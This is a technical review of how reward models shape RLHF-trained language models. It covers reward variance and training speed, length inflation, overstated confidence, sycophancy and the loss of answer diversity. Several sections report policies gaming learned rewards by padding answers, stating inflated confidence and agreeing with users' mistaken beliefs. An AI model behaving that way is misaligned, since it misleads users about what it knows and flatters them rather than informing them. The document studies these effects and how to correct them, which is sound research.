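*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe each time. The model trained against the largest reward model scored about 3 points higher on AIME25, a 30-problem mathematics competition, than the one trained against the smallest, a difference of about one problem. Coding scores differed by no more than 1%.

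The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. The original RewardBench did not predict these differences well, perhaps because most of the reward models already scored above 90 on it.

The researchers also kept the smallest reward model and changed how the optimizer used it. ArenaHard, reported below, is a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and its style-controlled version corrects for features such as length.

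| Optimizer settings | Best step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, every token counts equally | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| KL penalty, every answer counts equally | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| The same, with rewards squeezed between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

Between the last two rows, the ordinary chat score rose by about 2 points while AIME25 fell by about 2. The style-controlled chat score also fell, so part of the apparent chat improvement was probably style. Both runs used the same reward model, yet the change in AIME25 was two-thirds as large as the AIME25 difference between the smallest and largest reward models. Both effects amount to about one competition problem or less, so they are too imprecise to show which of the two causes is larger.

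The 72-billion-parameter reward model didn't need the KL penalty or the limits on rewards. In runs with a different 8-billion-parameter policy, the AIME25 score was 75.03 without them and 73.80 with them. A team that keeps optimizer settings chosen for a weak reward model could therefore underestimate a strong one.

All these scores come from the best checkpoint before training collapsed, so they exclude the damage that followed. With the smallest reward model and the settings in the first row, training was stable for only about 350 steps.

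## Accurate reward models that train a policy slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly, because training speed also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified form of training in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) and tested it on language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. This matters for attribution because slow progress can look like an optimizer problem even when the reward model causes it.

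### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the gold reward does. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to give to a prompt:

reward variance = average of (r − average r)², over answers drawn from the policy

This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently.

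In the made-up example below, reward models X and Y rank four answers in the same order and use the same range of scores. The last two columns show how often two policies give each answer.

| Answer | Score from X | Score from Y | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1% | 40% |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.02 | 33% | 20% |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.01 | 33% | 20% |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 33% | 20% |

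For the weak policy, the reward variance is 0.063 with X and 0.0079 with Y, about eight times lower. Y clearly separates the best answer from the other three but barely separates those three from each other, and the weak policy almost never gives the best answer. For the strong policy, Y has the higher variance, at 0.19 compared with 0.12 for X. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

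### Why low variance slows training

Suppose the policy has one trainable number for each answer, and raising the number makes that answer more likely. The slope of the average reward with respect to the number is

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

For the weak policy, the steepest slope of the objective is about 0.10 with X and 0.009 with Y. Under Y, the common answers all score close to the average, and the one answer that scores far above average is rare. The objective is nearly flat in every direction, so a method that follows the slope hardly changes the policy.

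A flat start would do little harm if the slope soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't do so quickly, because low variance also makes the slope's rate of change small. Their first theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward used in training. A variance eight times lower doubles the minimum time, and one a thousand times lower multiplies it by ten. The constant depends on the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights.

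This is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the other direction for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. It shows that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One is perfectly accurate, but all its scores lie in a tiny interval. The other gives a high score to one good answer and ranks all the remaining answers backwards. With n possible answers, the second model ranks only 2/n of the pairs correctly, or 0.2% for a thousand answers. Yet training with the second model raises the gold reward in a time that depends mainly on the good answer's initial probability, while training with the perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long.

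Multiplying the squeezed scores by a large number would undo this construction. But Razin and colleagues note that the perfectly accurate model could also give a high score to an answer the policy almost never produces, as Y does. Its scores would then cover the full range, so ordinary rescaling would not help. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are generally slow.

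A third theorem covers the reversal between the weak and strong policies. It shows that there are two reward models and two groups of policies with the same starting gold reward, such that each reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly.

All three proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small update steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The second and third proofs also assume one trainable number per answer for each prompt, so learning about one answer has no effect on similar answers. The first proof covers ordinary language models, but its constant could weaken the limit if the network's outputs became much more sensitive to its weights during training.

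### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. The starting policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open model, after SFT. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, labeling the answer with the higher gold reward as the winner of each pair. The models differed in how many of the prompts had answers from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback.

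The sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserved every ranking but left almost no difference between the scores on those prompts.

The researchers then divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts to put the rewards on a common scale. A variance of 0.63 then means that about 63% of the variation in scores is between answers to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts.

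| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

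They trained the policy three times against each reward with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The KL coefficient was 0.05.

Training on the squeezed gold reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after the first of six epochs, and 0.83 with the gain in the gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in the gold reward.

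That negative correlation depends heavily on the squeezed model. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two made training faster. The squeezed model separates variance from accuracy, but it does so by removing the training signal from half the prompts.

The run on the unaltered gold reward is more persuasive. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. The advantage didn't last, because the gold score levelled off sooner with the proxies and could later decline.

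The researchers repeated the experiment in four variants, with a smaller policy, different SFT data, a different gold reward and a different way of normalizing. The correlation between variance and the gain in training reward was still 0.66 to 0.94, but the correlation with the gain in gold reward fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance therefore predicts how fast a policy's training reward rises, but is much less informative about how much its gold reward will improve. An average of variance and accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than either alone.

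### Four reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues also paired four public reward models with six starting policies, again using RLOO. The table gives the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in brackets. The Instruct policies are Meta's chat versions of Llama.

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
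|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

Each of the three smaller policies did best with a different reward model. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average for all the larger policies, though its lead on the Instruct model was well within the variation between runs. The best reward model therefore sometimes changes with the policy.

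High reward variance isn't enough for a reward model to train a policy well, as RM-Gemma-2B shows. It had the highest variance for all six policies and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was the least accurate on the policies' answers, at 64% to 68%, against 70% to 76% for the others. On Pythia-2.8B, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised its own reward twice as much as training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised that model's reward (0.583 against 0.288), but it raised the gold reward little more than half as much.

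Every reward model had about half as much variance on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as on the SFT version of the same model, and the gains in gold reward were less than half as large. This fits the theory, but the Instruct model was already a finished chat model, so it may also have had less room to improve.

The pattern was different for the three smaller policies under GRPO. With Pythia-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B now had the lowest gain of the four reward models (0.067) and GRM-Gemma-2-2B the highest (0.131). With the SFT version of Llama, all four gains were within error of one another. If these runs sampled two answers per prompt, as the paper's general settings suggest, GRPO's division by the standard deviation produced the same pair of advantages however far apart the two scores were. Apart from the KL penalty, only the order of the scores could then have affected training.

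### Why rescaling may not help

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied the rewards to increase their variance and found the same trends as without the multiplication. They point out that when variance is low, noise may dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too. Their runs also used Adam, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying all the rewards by the same number probably did little except weaken the KL penalty.

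GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, which would largely have restored the signal that the squeezed gold reward lost, but the rescaling can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. If the variance falls to a quarter and nothing else changes, this minimum quadruples.

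*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. This improved win rates on two chat benchmarks with a learned Bradley-Terry reward, but made little difference when rewards were rare and noise-free. Low reward variance may therefore slow progress under RLOO and make updates noisy under GRPO, even with the same reward model.

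In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) spread the scores within each group of eight answers as widely as possible without changing their average or reversing the order of any pair. Each adjusted group has at most three distinct scores: the highest allowed, the lowest allowed and one in between. They trained Pythia four times against each of two reward models that Razin and colleagues had used, and the gold reward rose faster than under ordinary GRPO.

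This tests variance only indirectly, because GRPO cancels any uniform stretching of the scores. Take four equally likely answers with scores of 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. If scores can range from 0 to 1, the method changes them to 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO's advantages go from 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their overall spread stays the same, but the relative weights of the four answers change, which may be why training is faster.

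### When a wrong score speeds up training

In a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors help for a reason that variance doesn't capture. A mediocre answer that is common at the start can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the slope vanishes and training stalls. They prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long, and that a reward model can avoid it by wrongly giving the mediocre answer a very low score.

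The weak policy in the four-answer example has this problem. X initially pushes it towards the second-best answer about 16 times as strongly as towards the best one, while Y pushes it most strongly towards the best answer. If X is the gold reward, training on X brings quick early gains, but training on Y can reach the best answer sooner despite Y's lower variance.

Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to obey two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, a policy that got half credit for obeying either could end up learning only the easier one, while a policy that got credit only for obeying both could learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work.

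If the gold reward is correctness in mathematics, a policy trained on it for a fixed number of steps may stall and end up less capable than one trained on a faulty reward. The part of the capability cost that comes from the reward model can then be negative.

They also trained four policies against 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The correlation usually improved when they ignored errors where the wrongly favored answer still scored below the policy's average, since training rarely makes such answers more likely.

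A reward model's accuracy can predict policy results much better when the benchmark suits the purpose. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained Tülu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models with GRPO. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark, explained more than 60%.

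Reward models of similar accuracy can also differ in whether the policy keeps improving, as well as in how fast it learns. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each of two language-model judges that had comparable benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving. The other's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

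### How slow training could add to the capability cost

When a policy hardly improves under PPO, the cause may be PPO or its settings, or a reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues also saw extremely slow progress when the learning rate was too low or the KL coefficient too high. Sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts before training, as they did, is enough to estimate the reward variance.

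The slowness also depends on the optimizer. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. In theory, natural policy gradient can also overcome the flatness, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a language model.

Earlier training matters too. Razin reports in *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment* that SFT reduces the number of prompts with low reward variance. Reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the usual examples reached roughly the same performance as after SFT on the full set.

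A reward model with low variance can look harmless when policies are compared at a fixed number of steps, because a policy that has barely changed has had little opportunity to lose capability. The engineer may then train for longer or lower the KL coefficient to get the desired reward. On OpenLLaMA, reading scores fell as training continued, and smaller KL coefficients allowed more forgetting. Either change could plausibly add to the capability loss, and the engineer might then blame the optimizer for a loss that began with the reward model. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured rewards and not performance on capability benchmarks.

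In their experiments, however, policies trained with accurate reward models, including the squeezed one, typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence than policies trained with inaccurate ones. An accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly might therefore need more steps without causing more drift.

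## Tracing longer answers and overconfidence to a stage of training

After preference training, models often write longer answers and express more confidence in them. These changes are easier to trace than a lost ability because researchers can count the words or read the stated confidence on any prompt. Two studies looked for the source by changing one stage of training at a time. Their models are now old, but the method would work equally well for tracing a lost ability.

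### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one under instructions to be unhelpful. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

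The reward also rose. To measure how much of the increase came with longer answers, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each group before and after PPO. Suppose short answers earn a reward of 0 and long ones earn 1. The starting model writes 80% short answers. After PPO, it writes 80% long answers, and each kind earns 0.02 more than before. The average reward rises by 0.62, from 0.20 to 0.82, but answers of the same length improve by only 0.02, so about 3% of the gain is unrelated to length.

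On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the gain at equal length was 0.02, which leaves 2% of the gain for everything other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is less reliable because PPO's answers on WebGPT were so much longer than the starting model's that few could be matched with one of similar length. With a KL coefficient of 0.12, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. The calculation also can't distinguish padding from useful detail in the extra length.

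Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that measures only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

On WebGPT, where the target length was 156 tokens, language-model judges preferred the policy trained toward that target to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. With 500 test prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, so the learned reward did not clearly do better than a length target on any of the three datasets.

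Such judges tend to favor length themselves. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's agreement with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But that bias can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. PPO evidently changed something besides length, even though the reward measured only length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive filler, since the win rate fell to 53% without the penalty.

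### Changing PPO, then changing the reward model

To locate the cause, the researchers made four changes to the PPO stage. They tripled the KL coefficient, rescaled the rewards by their running average and spread, left overlong answers out of the updates, or subtracted a penalty for length. They also made three changes to the reward model's training data:

- Balanced data had as many pairs in which the longer answer won by a given margin as pairs in which it lost by that margin.
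- Mismatched pairs added examples in which a real answer to the prompt beat an answer to some other prompt.
- Hard pairs kept only the comparisons about which an earlier reward model had been unsure.

The table gives average answer length in tokens. A dash marks a combination with no usable policy, usually because the reward failed to rise.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
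| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| PPO: KL coefficient of 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| PPO: rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| PPO: long answers left out | 127 | – | – |
| PPO: length penalty | – | – | 72 |
| Reward model: balanced data | – | 148 | 82 |
| Reward model: mismatched pairs | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Reward model: hard pairs | 141 | 244 | 97 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the dominant source of the length bias, partly because answers still grew under every change to PPO. The table alone gives only weak support for this. Answers also grew in seven of the eight usable runs with a changed reward model. On WebGPT, the changes to PPO removed more of the growth than the changes to the reward model did, and tripling the KL coefficient removed 110 of the 130 extra tokens. (Stack is hard to read either way, because answers could not exceed about 256 tokens.)

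Other results are better evidence. On WebGPT, a tighter KL penalty reduced the growth in length, but length still accounted for 85% of the remaining reward gain. On RLCD, length's share rose from 73% to 81%. PPO's settings therefore affected how far the policy moved much more than the direction. The balanced data on Stack did change the direction, making answers 55 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Judges preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time.

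A side experiment provides even stronger evidence. The researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, where a short refusal often wins, and its scores correlated with answer length at about −0.3. PPO against this reward model did not lengthen the answers, although it should have if PPO itself caused the growth.

The bias toward longer answers also seems to come partly from how reward models learn, not only from what annotators like. On WebGPT, the longer answer won just 55.7% of the comparisons, the smallest imbalance of the three datasets. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, the highest of the three. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models were unsure about most training pairs and confident mainly about those where the longer answer won. Length was the easiest pattern to learn, so the reward models developed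 a strong preference for it from a mild one in the data.

No fix to the reward model worked on every dataset. Balancing the WebGPT data cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length was still 0.62 after balancing. DPO, which has no separate reward model to fix, lengthened answers on all three datasets.

### When the same reward model shortens answers

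More recent work shows that a reward model's effect on length depends on the training prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared two sources of reward for reinforcement learning, a reward model and a program that checks answers. On AlpacaEval's chat prompts, the starting model wrote 668 tokens on average. After training with the reward model, the average fell to 400 tokens if the training prompts were mathematics and rose to 729 if they were chat. The policies trained with the answer checker averaged 434 to 440 tokens.

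Output can also grow in text that the reward model never scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that output grew rapidly during preference training, mostly in the model's reasoning before its answer, but the reward model scored only the answer. Longer reasoning may have raised the reward by improving the answers. In that case, the reward model would have increased length without being biased towards it.

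Much of the growth in answer length is avoidable, at least in some setups. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the rewards to discourage needless length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

### Reward models that favor stated confidence

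A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the probabilities the model assigned to its answers were less well calibrated after post-training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding as background for a study of the confidence that models express in words.

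They began by testing reward models without training any policy. They made two copies of each RewardBench answer that differed only in an added line, which gave a random confidence score that was high (7 to 10) in one copy and low (0 to 3) in the other. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when annotators had rejected the answer. The preference was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

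Next came two repairs. PPO-M trains the reward model further on answers with such lines attached. It should learn to score a preferred answer higher when the stated confidence is high, and a rejected answer higher when the stated confidence is low. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It deletes the confidence line before scoring the answer and then applies

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

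with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the recent average gains another point for full confidence and loses a point for none. For an answer 1 point below average, it is the other way round.

Leng and colleagues tested both on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The figures below are averages over their six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, common sense, truthfulness, counting and professional knowledge. The models had to answer without showing their working.

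| Training | Llama error | Llama accuracy | Mistral error | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 | 51.5% | 39.6 | 55.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 41.1 | 54.1% | 40.1 | 55.7% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 45.9 | 53.8% | 41.1 | 55.4% |
| PPO-M | 37.5 | 54.4% | 32.7 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 33.4 | 53.6% | 35.3 | 55.1% |

The cleanest comparison is between the third row and PPO-M, which used the same prompts and PPO settings and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model lowered the calibration error by 8.4 points on both models, while accuracy rose by 0.6 points on Llama and 0.3 on Mistral. So the reward model caused a good part of the overconfidence, and removing that part did not lower accuracy. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, was also about the same, at 8.05 after PPO-M and 8.00 after ordinary PPO.

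Ordinary PPO did not make calibration worse on Llama, although the paper's text says that it generally does. One reason is that its training prompts never included a request for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores rarely applied. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts included this request, calibration error rose from 41.1 to 45.9. A flaw in a reward model may have no effect until the training prompts elicit the behavior that the model wrongly rewards.

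Calibration error also depends on both confidence and accuracy. On GSM8K with working allowed, PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered its calibration error from 43.7 to 25.7. Adding accuracy and error gives an average stated confidence of about 98% before PPO and over 99% after it. The error therefore fell because accuracy rose, while stated confidence stayed almost the same.

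The improvement from PPO-M is also partly superficial. On one benchmark, the most common confidence score was 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M, and a policy can lower its calibration error just by stating slightly lower confidence on every answer. A stricter test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. Averaged over the six benchmarks, this was 55% for the starting Llama model, 51% after PPO with confidence prompts and 56% after PPO-M. The corrected reward model reversed the loss from PPO, but the stated confidence was still nearly uninformative.

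### Agreement with the user, and a formula for the split

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, also tends to grow in preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much of the growth comes from the reward and how much from the optimization. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user's mistake with probability p. For the ideal policy under a strong KL penalty, the change in that probability is approximately

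p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

The difference in average rewards determines whether agreement rises or falls, and β affects how much it changes. If the starting model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time (p = 30%), agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting, and β is 5, agreement rises by about 2 points. Halving β makes the rise about 4 points, and reversing the difference in rewards makes agreement fall instead. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, p is zero and agreement stays at zero.

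This division doesn't always hold when the penalty is weak, because the strength of the optimization can then decide the direction of the change as well as its size. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one in twenty corrections scores 10 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so light optimization increases agreement. But strong optimization concentrates on the answers that score 10, all of which are corrections, so agreement falls.

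To test the prediction, the researchers took prompts from SycophancyEval, a test set in which users suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model generate 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-N with a different model. As N increased, it chose sycophantic answers more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Best-of-N doesn't update the model's weights, so the change must come from the reward model's ranking.

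The size of the reward gap is less certain. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, and the comparison did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging style more than agreement itself.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and annotators who fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward favors agreement exactly when the annotators do on average. Even a perfectly trained reward model would then reproduce the bias, so correcting it calls for different comparisons rather than a better reward model. The length bias on WebGPT differs because the reward model made it much stronger than it was in the data.

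### When a change of style lowers a score

None of these habits is itself a loss of ability, but each can lower a benchmark score. Extra words reduce F1 on reading tests such as SQuAD, and an answer that runs into a token limit may stop before its conclusion. Writing too little can lower scores far more. The PPO-trained Llama model in Leng and colleagues' experiments solved 73.9% of GSM8K problems when it could write out its working and 11.0% when it had to answer at once. If preference training taught a model to skip its working, its score could fall sharply while its underlying ability stayed the same.

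Overconfidence has no effect on an ordinary accuracy score, because a wrong answer is scored the same however sure the model sounds. It lowers the score when the benchmark grades calibration or gives credit for admitting ignorance. Sycophancy lowers the score when the question hints at a wrong answer, which most benchmark questions don't. To separate style from ability, experimenters can fix the answer format, give every model the same space for reasoning, and check whether the drop in score remains.

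Correcting one of these habits can itself reduce capability. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a public reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They did four training runs at each of two penalty strengths and four without the penalty. As the penalty increased to its highest level, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a free-form test of factual recall, fell from 56% to 41%. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

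Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the decline in capability came from the change to the reward. The model may not have lost knowledge, because its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. Lamparth and colleagues think discouraging length also discourages hedging, which pushes the policy towards confident statements.

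They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even for someone who knows the true reward. Checking a correction therefore requires examining the answers that the corrected reward selects. In one such check, they applied a published length correction to five reward models. On chat answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But for one of the five models, accuracy on GSM8K problems fell by 3.6 points when the corrected model chose the answers by best-of-N.

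## Loss of diversity under an accurate reward

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. This reduces capability when a user can sample many answers to the same problem, because a model that repeats one approach will repeat its failures. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates this with geometry problems, which a model can try to solve with classical constructions or with coordinates. Suppose that 60 of 100 problems can be solved only with constructions and the other 40 only with coordinates, and that the right method always works. One policy uses constructions 60% of the time and coordinates 40% of the time, while another always uses constructions.

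| Attempts (k) | Pass@k, mixed policy | Pass@k, single-method policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 60% |
| 5 | 96% | 60% |
| 16 | almost 100% | 60% |

The single-method policy scores better with one attempt and much worse with five. On a benchmark that allows only one attempt, the loss of variety would therefore appear as an improvement.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Some blame the training objective, others blame annotators' preferences, and some of the evidence points to SFT, which happens before preference training. Each of these explanations could hold even if the reward model accurately predicts what annotators prefer.

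### How the objective amplifies a preference

Under the ideal-policy formula, the odds between two answers are

policy odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, an exact Bradley-Terry reward has a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), so

policy odds = reference odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the more popular answer when the reference policy gives both equally often.

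| Annotators who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, training turns a modest majority preference into near-certainty, even though the reward is exactly right.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually ignores the minority's preference. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With the right weight on this bonus, the ideal policy gives each answer as often as the reward model implies people prefer it. In PPO experiments, a version of this method reduced the divergence between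 the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B. Much of the divergence remained, and it doesn't measure whether the policies could solve more problems.

Both groups blame the KL penalty, which is a little misleading. Xiao and colleagues themselves prove that without any penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. The two positions are compatible. The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a penalty for answers that the reference policy finds improbable, and β sets the strength of both. A developer who lowers β to let the policy learn therefore also weakens the entropy bonus that keeps answers varied. Slocum and colleagues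 give the two parts separate coefficients, and report more varied answers and higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the policy gets repeated attempts.

A KL penalty also does little to prevent this kind of loss. If a policy has 100 equally likely answers and drops 99 of them, its KL divergence from the original policy is only log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward.

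The table's values of β assume rewards in Bradley-Terry units, but many PPO implementations rescale rewards. Amplifying a majority can also be desirable. On HH-RLHF, annotators disagree roughly 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that if such disagreement is random error, favoring the majority filters it out. Favoring the majority does harm when the minority has a different but legitimate taste, or when the minority's preferred method is the one that solves the problem.

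### When several answers are equally good

When two answers have the same reward, however, the reward gap in the formula is zero, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasize that in this case training never raises the odds of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. If the reference policy strongly favors one of several equally rewarded solutions, so will the ideal policy.

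*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct answers unchanged. An existing imbalance among correct answers is therefore preserved but doesn't get worse. The paper also argues that ordinary training can't reach that limit.

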